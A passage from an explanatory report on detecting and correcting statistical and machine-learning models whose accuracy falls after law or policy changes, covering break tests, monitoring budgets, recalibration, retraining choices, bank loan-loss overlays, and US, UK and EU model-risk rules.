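Early missed payments can also overstate later defaults. When student-loan bills resumed after 43 months, a borrower could miss the first payment because they had forgotten the loan or their contact details were out of date. Such borrowers may catch up more often than those in the training data. And if a rule pauses payments or keeps missed ones off credit files, as the forbearance rule did, the data won't show early repayment trouble at all.

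Counting only finished loans also biases the sample, because a recent loan has finished only if the borrower defaulted or repaid early. To reduce this bias, Leest and colleagues limited their loan test to the first 24 months of the evaluation period.

### Testing at a known date

A monitor that doesn't know when a change might come has to look everywhere. A deployer who has listed the rules a model depends on already has the dates. The documentation for the statistics package Stata gives the standard model of a break at date b:

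y = xβ + ε up to b, and y = x(β + δ) + ε after b

The test asks whether δ is zero. It is known as the Chow test, after a paper of 1960. For a default model, the simplest version takes the model's own log-odds z as the input and estimates

actual log-odds = z up to b, and δ₀ + (1 + δ₁)z after b

If the rule raised every borrower's log-odds equally and the default rate rose from 4% to 6%, δ₀ would be about 0.43 and δ₁ would be zero. A negative δ₁ means that the model's scores now separate good and bad borrowers less well, which a uniform correction can't fix.

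When the date of a change is unknown, the usual approach is to compute the statistic for every possible date and take the largest. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, showed how to test whether that maximum is significant. The threshold has to be higher than for a single date because the largest of many statistics is often high by chance. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives an example with seven coefficients, where the threshold for significance at the 1% level is 26.72 after a search, compared with 18.48 for a date fixed in advance. The largest statistic in the example is 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 after a search but would have one of about 0.0003 at a known date. Hansen also warns that the usual threshold for a search is wrong if the inputs have shifted, as they often do when a rule changes.

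The date tested for a break has to come from the text of the rule. An analyst who picks the date after noticing a jump in a chart has already searched the data, so the lower threshold for a known date doesn't apply. Testing many rules also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 dates are tested at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so each test should use a level of about 0.25% to keep the overall chance near 5%.

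People also don't always respond on the effective date. If a rule has no effect for six weeks and its full effect after that, a test on the first eight weeks of data will measure only a quarter of the effect on average. Apple's tracking rule had a delay of roughly six weeks. When a tax is announced in advance, the data shifts before the effective date because people buy early. One remedy is to exclude the data from the announcement until the adjustment ends, though this delays the answer.

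### Comparison groups

A break at the right date could still have another cause. Suppose one state ends a relief programme, a second state keeps it, and the model predicts 4% defaults in both. Afterwards the rates are 6.2% in the first and 4.5% in the second. The 0.5-point excess in the second state is probably due to the economy or to the model's age, and the rule accounts for the other 1.7 points:

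effect = (6.2 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 4.0) = 1.7

Subtracting each group's predicted rate before comparing the groups adjusts for differences between the two states' borrowers, as far as the model captures them. The comparison needs more data because both groups' rates are uncertain. Telling 6% from 4% takes about 1,470 loans in each group, compared with 680 when the lender compares one group with a fixed prediction.

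The comparison group can also be a product or a type of customer, as in the comparisons of mortgages with car loans and purchase ads with click ads. A lender could compare people who have student loans with people who don't.

Knowing whom a rule affects also makes a small effect easier to detect. Suppose a rule raises defaults from 4% to 6% for a tenth of borrowers and does nothing to the rest. The overall rate rises only to 4.2%, and detecting that takes about 60,000 loans. A lender that looks only at the affected borrowers needs 680 of their loans, which it would have after about 6,800 loans in total.

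The comparison fails if the rule affects the other group indirectly. After the American switch to chip cards, in-person fraud fell by 2.8 basis points in a year and remote fraud rose by 3.3. A bank that used remote payments as its unaffected group would estimate that the rule cut in-person fraud by 6.1 basis points, more than twice the actual fall, and would double-count any fraud that had moved online. Before relying on a comparison group, a deployer can check that the model's errors in both groups moved together in earlier years, and that the same calculation gives a result close to zero for a date when no rule changed.

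### Separating a real change from a data fault

Companies often change their own systems to comply with a new rule, so a pipeline can break on the very day the world changes. The method that Leest and colleagues propose relies on information the pipeline can record about itself, such as whether a table join succeeded, how old a stored value is and which version of the code produced it. It has four steps:

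1. Compare these records between an old batch with known outcomes and the new one, to find which operations have changed.
2. Reproduce the fault in the old batch. If 60% of ages are now missing, blank out the same share of old ages and fill them in as the pipeline does.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new mix of customers, using only inputs that the fault didn't touch.
4. Run the model on the altered old cases and score it against their known outcomes.

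On twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, this method estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.026, compared with 0.040 for reweighting alone and 0.048 for assuming no change. It was usually the best method, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming that F1 had not changed came closest.

The same procedure can show which fault is worth fixing by restoring one operation at a time. A 12-week test on the music-streaming data simulated five faults. In week 6, many customers were not matched to their profiles, but repairing that fault would hardly have helped, while a wrong payment code did far more damage.

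A lender could treat a reporting rule like a fault. If 5% of current borrowers are in forbearance, blanking out missed payments on a matching share of old loans would show how much accuracy the scores lose. This extension is untested. The method also takes outcomes from the old batch, so it assumes that similar customers still behave as they did, a limit that matters more for rules than for faults. In week 8 of the streaming test, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled, the model's performance fell sharply, and the method missed the drop. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause. They also simulated the faults and, in the main tests, told the method which operations had broken.

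### Choosing which outcomes to check

In some fields a deployer can pay to learn an outcome sooner, for example by having an investigator review a payment. The deployer then has to decide how to use a limited number of checks.

Priye and colleagues tested a monitor on a system that sorts users' requests and acts only when it is confident. To create pure concept shift, they kept the requests the same and turned a small share of correct, confident answers into errors. With a 2.5% shift, the monitor raised an alarm within 2,000 cases only 11.3% of the time.

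This is unsurprising because the monitor labelled only 5% of traffic, about 100 of 2,000 cases, so its sample would have included two or three extra errors. It also tested two signals at 40 checkpoints and divided its allowance for false alarms among those 80 tests. In the loan example, detecting a rise from 4% to 6.5% takes about 450 outcomes in a single test at the 5% level, and about 1,130 if the lender splits that 5% over 80 tests. A single test at a known date avoids most of that increase.

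A monitor can instead use the inputs to decide when to collect labels. A monitor that checks only one case in 100 can miss the start of a change by 99 cases, however well it uses the results. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) proved that any monitor that chooses its checks only from past outcomes has a delay of this kind, about 1/b cases for a checking rate b, on top of the time it takes to gather evidence. A monitor that checks every case once the inputs look unusual can avoid this delay if the harmful change also shifts the inputs.

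Cao tested this on American census data, with models trained in California and used elsewhere. For a model that predicts income, the input-triggered monitor normally checked 1% of cases and detected harmful shifts after 1,063 to 2,030 cases. The best monitor that used only outcomes took about 3.5 times as long at that checking rate, and 12 to 13 times as long at a rate of 0.2%.

The trigger did badly when errors rose but the inputs stayed the same. On a model of commuting time with a checking rate of 0.2%, it missed the change in all 500 runs of 200,000 cases each. At that rate, it would have needed about 1.27 million cases to gather enough evidence. The outcome-only monitor missed the change in 2 of the 500 runs, and a combination of the two missed it in 49.

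A harmless change can also lead to many checks. The inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the income model's error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The monitor raises an alarm based only on outcomes, so the DC shift did not count as evidence against the model, but it did lead the monitor to check more than 99.7% of DC cases. A deployer who knows when a rule takes effect and expects it to leave the inputs unchanged can do better by raising the checking rate on that date, regardless of the inputs.

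### False alarms

With enough data, a statistical test detects changes that don't matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15% and rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, while the population stability index (PSI) is only about 0.0001. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every such test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice.

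Repeated testing adds more false alarms. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that a limit on the chance of a false alarm at each step doesn't hold over a whole run, where the chance of at least one is much higher. Its monitor tracks quantities whose average doesn't change under label shift, such as the share of flu patients who have a fever. If that share changes, something other than label shift has happened.

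False alarms do the most harm when each one triggers a retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) tested a system that can also raise an alert or return to an older model. Over 30 runs on one data stream, it retrained 60 times before the first artificial shift, while a simpler version without those options retrained 510 times. Some of the early retraining may have been justified, because the stream already contained real drift. The full system also retrained less in general, and the share of its retraining that came before the shift was smaller than the simpler version's on only three of five streams.

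A calendar of rule changes helps a deployer judge whether an alarm is likely to be real. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks without one. If a harmful shift begins in one week in a hundred, only 14% of alarms are real. If a listed rule takes effect this week and has a 30% chance of harming the model, an alarm is 87% likely to be real. An alarm can therefore justify an immediate investigation in a week when such a rule takes effect, but only a check of the following week's data at other times.

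## Correcting the model, and the duty to do so

When monitoring shows that a rule change has made a model less accurate, the deployer has to choose a correction. The common corrections differ mainly in how much data they need from after the change.

| Remedy | What it does | Data needed from the new regime |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Adds an amount that someone sets by hand | None |
| Intercept correction | Adds the model's average recent error to each new forecast | A few outcomes |
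| Recalibration | Adjusts the level, and sometimes the spread, of predicted probabilities | Hundreds of outcomes or more |
| Retraining on recent data | Estimates every number in the model again | Enough to estimate them all |
| Separate model per regime | Keeps one set of numbers for each policy regime | Enough for each regime, and a record of which regime applied |
| Handing cases to people | Stops using the model for some cases | None, but it takes staff time |

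A deployer can use several of these corrections in turn. A supermarket facing a drinks tax might start with an overlay, switch to an intercept correction after a few weeks of sales, and retrain a year later. A company that bought its model has fewer options. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* notes that a bank might not receive the code, data or method behind a vendor's product. A lender that buys credit scores can adjust how it uses them but can't retrain the model that produces them.

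### Correcting the level of a forecast

An overlay is a manual adjustment to a model's output for a known event that the model can't reflect. The supermarket's cut of 15.2%, borrowed from two other cities, is an example. An intercept correction uses the model's own recent errors instead. If f is the forecast and y the actual figure, then

corrected forecast = next f + average of (y − f) over the last m periods

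Intercept correction is named after the intercept, the constant term in a regression equation, because adding the same amount to every forecast is equivalent to changing that constant. Suppose the supermarket's model keeps forecasting 1,000 crates a week, and sales in the first three weeks of the tax are 840, 860 and 850. The errors are −160, −140 and −150, which average −150, so the next corrected forecast is 850.

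Three errors give only a rough estimate of the shift. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of σ, a correction based on m weeks of data removes a squared error of δ², where δ is the true shift, and adds one of σ²/m. It therefore helps when δ is greater than σ/√m. With a standard deviation of 60 crates and three weeks of data, the shift has to exceed about 35 crates.

The correction also assumes that the shift will continue. Around a tax date, or with GDPNow's gold error, the shift reverses and the correction makes the next forecast worse.

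In *TEFL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) add a small module to a neural forecaster that learns how to correct new forecasts using past errors. The forecaster predicts many steps at once, so some of the errors in its latest forecast are still unknown. The module therefore uses the most recent forecast with a complete set of errors, which for a model forecasting 96 hours ahead is the one made 96 hours ago. Across ten datasets and five types of network, the correction cut the average absolute error by 5% to 10%, and by up to 19.5% in tests with abrupt changes.

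After a new rule takes effect, a 96-hour forecaster would wait four days for its first complete set of errors, and a lender predicting twelve-month defaults would wait a year. The module could also correct too little after a permanent rule change if most errors in its training data had faded quickly.

### Recalibrating probabilities

A lender or court can recalibrate a model's log-odds z with two numbers:

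z′ = a + b · z

Changing a shifts every prediction by the same amount. A value of b below 1 pulls the predictions closer together. Neither changes how the cases rank, as long as b is positive.

The Colorado bail tool shows why the second number can matter. In Denver in 2014, its forecasts of missed court dates were about right for low-risk defendants but far too high for the riskiest. The last two columns below show the forecasts after fitting a alone, and after fitting a and b together, to Denver's four observed rates. All figures are percentages.

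| Risk category | Forecast | Observed | Only a adjusted | Both adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 23 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 (highest) | 49 | 23 | 39 | 26 |

Adjusting only the level leaves the top category 16 points too high and makes the bottom two too low. Adjusting both numbers leaves no category more than three points off. This fit is tested on the same rates used to make it and counts each category equally, so a court would have to check the adjusted forecasts on the next year's cases.

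Recalibration also needs more outcomes than one might expect. In the earlier loan example, a rule raised the true default rate to 6%, and the lender then had 680 finished loans, 41 of them in default. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate is about 4.2% to 7.8%, so a correction based on those loans could easily be off by almost a third. A lender that recalibrates on much smaller batches will partly be responding to random variation, which Upstart blamed for some of its tightening in 2025.

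### When to discard old data

Retraining a model requires deciding how much old data to keep. Suppose a shop wants to estimate its average monthly sales after a tax, and has n monthly figures from before the tax and k from after it. The figures are independent with variance σ², and the tax moved their average by δ.

If the shop uses only the new figures, its estimate has an expected squared error of σ²/k. If it averages all of them, the variance falls to σ²/(n + k), but the old figures pull the estimate away from the new average by nδ/(n + k). The expected squared error is then

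σ²/(n + k) + n²δ²/(n + k)²

The shop should use only the new figures if σ²/k is smaller than this. Subtracting σ²/(n + k) from both sides gives

nσ² / (k(n + k)) < n²δ² / (n + k)²

and multiplying both sides by (n + k)²/(n²σ²) gives

1/k + 1/n < δ²/σ²

With 36 old months and 4 new ones, the left side is 0.278, so the shift has to exceed about 0.53σ. If monthly sales have a standard deviation of 10 machines, that is a little over 5 machines. The table gives the typical error of each estimate, which is the square root of its expected squared error.

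| Shift in average sales | Error using 4 new months | Error using all 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 machines | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 5.3 machines | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 machines | 5.0 | 9.1 |

The threshold falls as new data arrive. It is about one standard deviation one month after the tax and a third of one after a year. If the shift is smaller than σ/√n, here a sixth of a standard deviation, discarding the old data never helps.

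The shop doesn't have to choose between all and nothing. The best weight on the old average is

w = (σ²/k) / (σ²/k + σ²/n + δ²)

For a shift of 10 machines, w is 20% and the typical error falls from 5.0 to 4.5. For a shift of 3 machines, w is 68% and the error is 2.8.

All of this requires some idea of δ. With four months of sales data, the shop can barely distinguish a shift at the threshold from no shift, because the threshold equals the standard error of the shop's own estimate. An outside estimate, such as the effect of the same tax in another city, is most useful in these early months.

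The formula also covers only a single average. When a model has many coefficients, the error from estimating them on k new cases grows roughly in proportion to their number, and nobody can fit ten coefficients to four observations without further assumptions. A deployer with little new data should therefore update only the few numbers that the rule probably changed. The French forecasters' lockdown results fit this advice, since fine-tuning changed the coefficients on past load but barely changed the temperature curve.

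### Forecasters with short and long histories

*SynForecast* shows, using artificial breaks, that a long history does not always make forecasts worse after a break. The researchers generated each series both with and without the break, so any difference in a method's error between the two versions was due to the break. AutoETS, which uses the whole history, handled a six-month-old break far better than a neural network that used only the last 18 months.

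The reason is probably that AutoETS is based on exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight:

new level = α · latest figure + (1 − α) · old level

If α is 0.3, only 12% of the old level's influence remains after six months (0.7⁶). A long history does little harm if the method gives old data less and less weight. The artificial breaks were permanent and three standard deviations in size, far above the threshold for discarding old data, so the test provides little evidence about small or temporary rule changes.

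Another experiment from the same work shows how much data retraining can need. The researchers trained a network on artificial series, then fine-tuned it for a fixed number of steps on real series from a forecasting competition. With only 16 quarters, 36 months or 28 days of history, fine-tuning made the errors 26% to 45% larger than leaving the network alone. With the full history, it reduced them by 9% to 13%. On hourly data, the original network was so poor that fine-tuning helped at every length of history. A network trained from scratch on the real series needed about 172 months of data, more than 14 years, to match the one trained only on artificial series.

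These real series were short but had no deliberate break, so the experiment measures how much a small sample hurts accuracy, not how much dropping outdated data helps. The researchers also work at Nixtla, which develops the software. Still, a company that retrains a neural network on four months of sales since the tax change would probably do worse than one that corrects the level of the old network's forecasts. The team suggests using held-out data to choose the number of fine-tuning steps, with zero as an option.

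### Keeping the old model

Many rules are temporary, and a deployer who retrains for one can be left with the wrong model when it ends. Suppose a one-year tax lowers a shop's average sales from 100 machines a month to 85. A model that averages the last 12 months of sales forecasts 85 on the day the tax expires. Each month, one month of untaxed sales replaces one of taxed sales, so the forecast rises by only 1.25 machines a month and takes a year to return to 100. If the shop had kept the old model, it could have switched back on the expiry date.

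The old model may not fit exactly when a rule ends, because behaviour doesn't always return to normal, as American shops found after the shutdown orders. The deployer can run the old model in the background while the rule lasts and for a few weeks afterwards, and switch back to it once its forecasts are better than the current model's.

If the same rules repeatedly take effect and lapse, a deployer can keep a separate model for each regime. This works well for a recurring sales-tax holiday, where each holiday adds data to the same model. But five rules that can each be on or off make 32 regimes, and most of them would have little or no data. It is usually better to estimate the stable relationships on all the data and let only a few coefficients differ between regimes. Either way, the deployer needs to record which rules applied to each case, because sales figures alone won't show this later.

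### Handing cases to people

When a rule change makes a model's ranking unreliable for one group, and too few outcomes exist to correct it, the deployer can stop using the model for that group and have staff review those cases instead. If a lender receives 2,000 applications a month and a relief programme affects 5% of the applicants, staff have 100 cases to review. At half an hour each, that takes 50 hours a month.

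A loan officer can ask when an applicant's benefits end, which a credit report doesn't show. But the officer's experience also comes from lending under the old rules, so a human decision isn't necessarily better than the model's. The lender should record these decisions and their outcomes, since they are the training data for correcting the model later. If the lender refuses everyone in the group, it will never learn how many would have repaid.

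### Overlays on loan-loss models

Banks have used overlays on a large scale in their accounts. Under the accounting standard IFRS 9, banks set money aside for loan losses before borrowers default. A simple version of the calculation multiplies the amount lent by the probability of default and by the share lost in a default. For €1 billion of loans with a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss in a default, the bank sets aside €8 million.

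A relief programme can distort that calculation in either direction. If payment pauses keep missed payments out of the records, a model based on those records may predict too few losses. A model that relies on unemployment may predict too many losses while benefits replace lost wages. Suppose the bank expects a default rate of 3% once relief ends. It could add €4 million to the model's total by hand, which is an overlay, or raise the default probability inside the model, which supervisors call an in-model adjustment. An in-model adjustment shows which loans carry the extra risk, so it can also affect how the bank classifies them.

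Banco de España explains that traditional loan-loss models capture new kinds of risk poorly because they lack historical data on those risks, and that banks commonly adjust either the data or the output. In *Overlays and in-model adjustments* (May 2023), McCaul and Walter, two supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB), noted that energy supply, geopolitics and inflation had become concerns as the pandemic receded. According to the ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the ECB sent individual banks numerous findings after its 2023 review and told them how it expected them to fix the weaknesses. It also collected information on overlays from 53 large banks and checked their progress since that review.

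According to KPMG (2024), the ECB's results showed some progress but suggested that many banks still set aside too little for new risks and that some set aside nothing. Yet d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) reports that some European banks' top-level adjustments were still at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, and warns that this leaves substantial room for earnings management. A bank that releases an old €4 million overlay in a weak quarter raises that quarter's pre-tax profit by €4 million, whether or not its loans have become safer.

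Both complaints can be true, since a bank can keep an old adjustment and neglect a new risk. KPMG and d-fine are consultancies with an interest in banks improving their models, and some of the remaining adjustments may now cover risks other than the pandemic. The published figures also don't separate overlays made because of relief rules from those made because of the pandemic itself. Still, they suggest that an overlay needs an end date, or at least a date when someone has to justify it again.

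The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), which supervises British banks, proposed something similar in a consultation draft. Under the draft, any exception allowing a bank to use a model despite its problems should be temporary, include an adjustment to the model's output, and have senior management's support. Banks should also decide in advance how far a model's performance may deviate from expectations. If it exceeds that limit, they could use an alternative model, review the results more closely, or recalibrate or rebuild the model.

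### What bank supervisors expect

In the United States, the best-known guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

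Under the new guidance, banks monitor whether a model still performs as expected given changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". Changes in law aren't on the list. A reporting rule like the one in the CARES Act is arguably a change in data relevance, but a bank could follow the guidance and notice worse predictions without looking for the rule that caused them. The Federal Reserve's listed remedies include overlays, recalibration and redevelopment.

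The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so it creates no duty in the strict sense. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's chatbot that quotes a superseded tax rule. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

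*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), a statement from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The regulator expects these firms to test models regularly, assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, and have procedures for underperforming models and for independent review of manual adjustments.

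The 2023 text also warns that a model may stop being suitable when its assumptions no longer hold, such as the assumption that relationships in historical data will continue. This warning describes concept shift and would cover a shift caused by a new law, but neither it nor the five principles name changes in law as something to track. The Prudential Regulation Authority's online rulebook noted in August 2026 that the regulator had since updated the statement.

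### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further because its duties are legally binding. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use it, and applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" uses. These include credit assessment and uses in employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

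Article 72 of the AI Act (reproduced by Springlex, 2024) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26, whose current text is given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

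Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This comes closest to a duty to watch for rule changes, but a lender has little control over what other lenders report to a credit bureau. The duty also does not cover pure concept shift, where the inputs remain representative while the outcomes change, as happened for the courier after the speed limit fell. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

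These duties don't apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules, including Article 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment didn't change the date for Article 72, but that article concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice it won't apply until the same dates.

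Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. The exemption gives a lender with an older model a reason to prefer an overlay or a recalibration to a redesign, even when a new law has changed the relationships the model relies on.

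Neither the American guidance nor these articles of the AI Act requires a deployer to track changes in law as a cause of model failure. The European Commission could still recommend it in the guidance and template for providers' monitoring plans, which it has until 2 September 2027 to publish.
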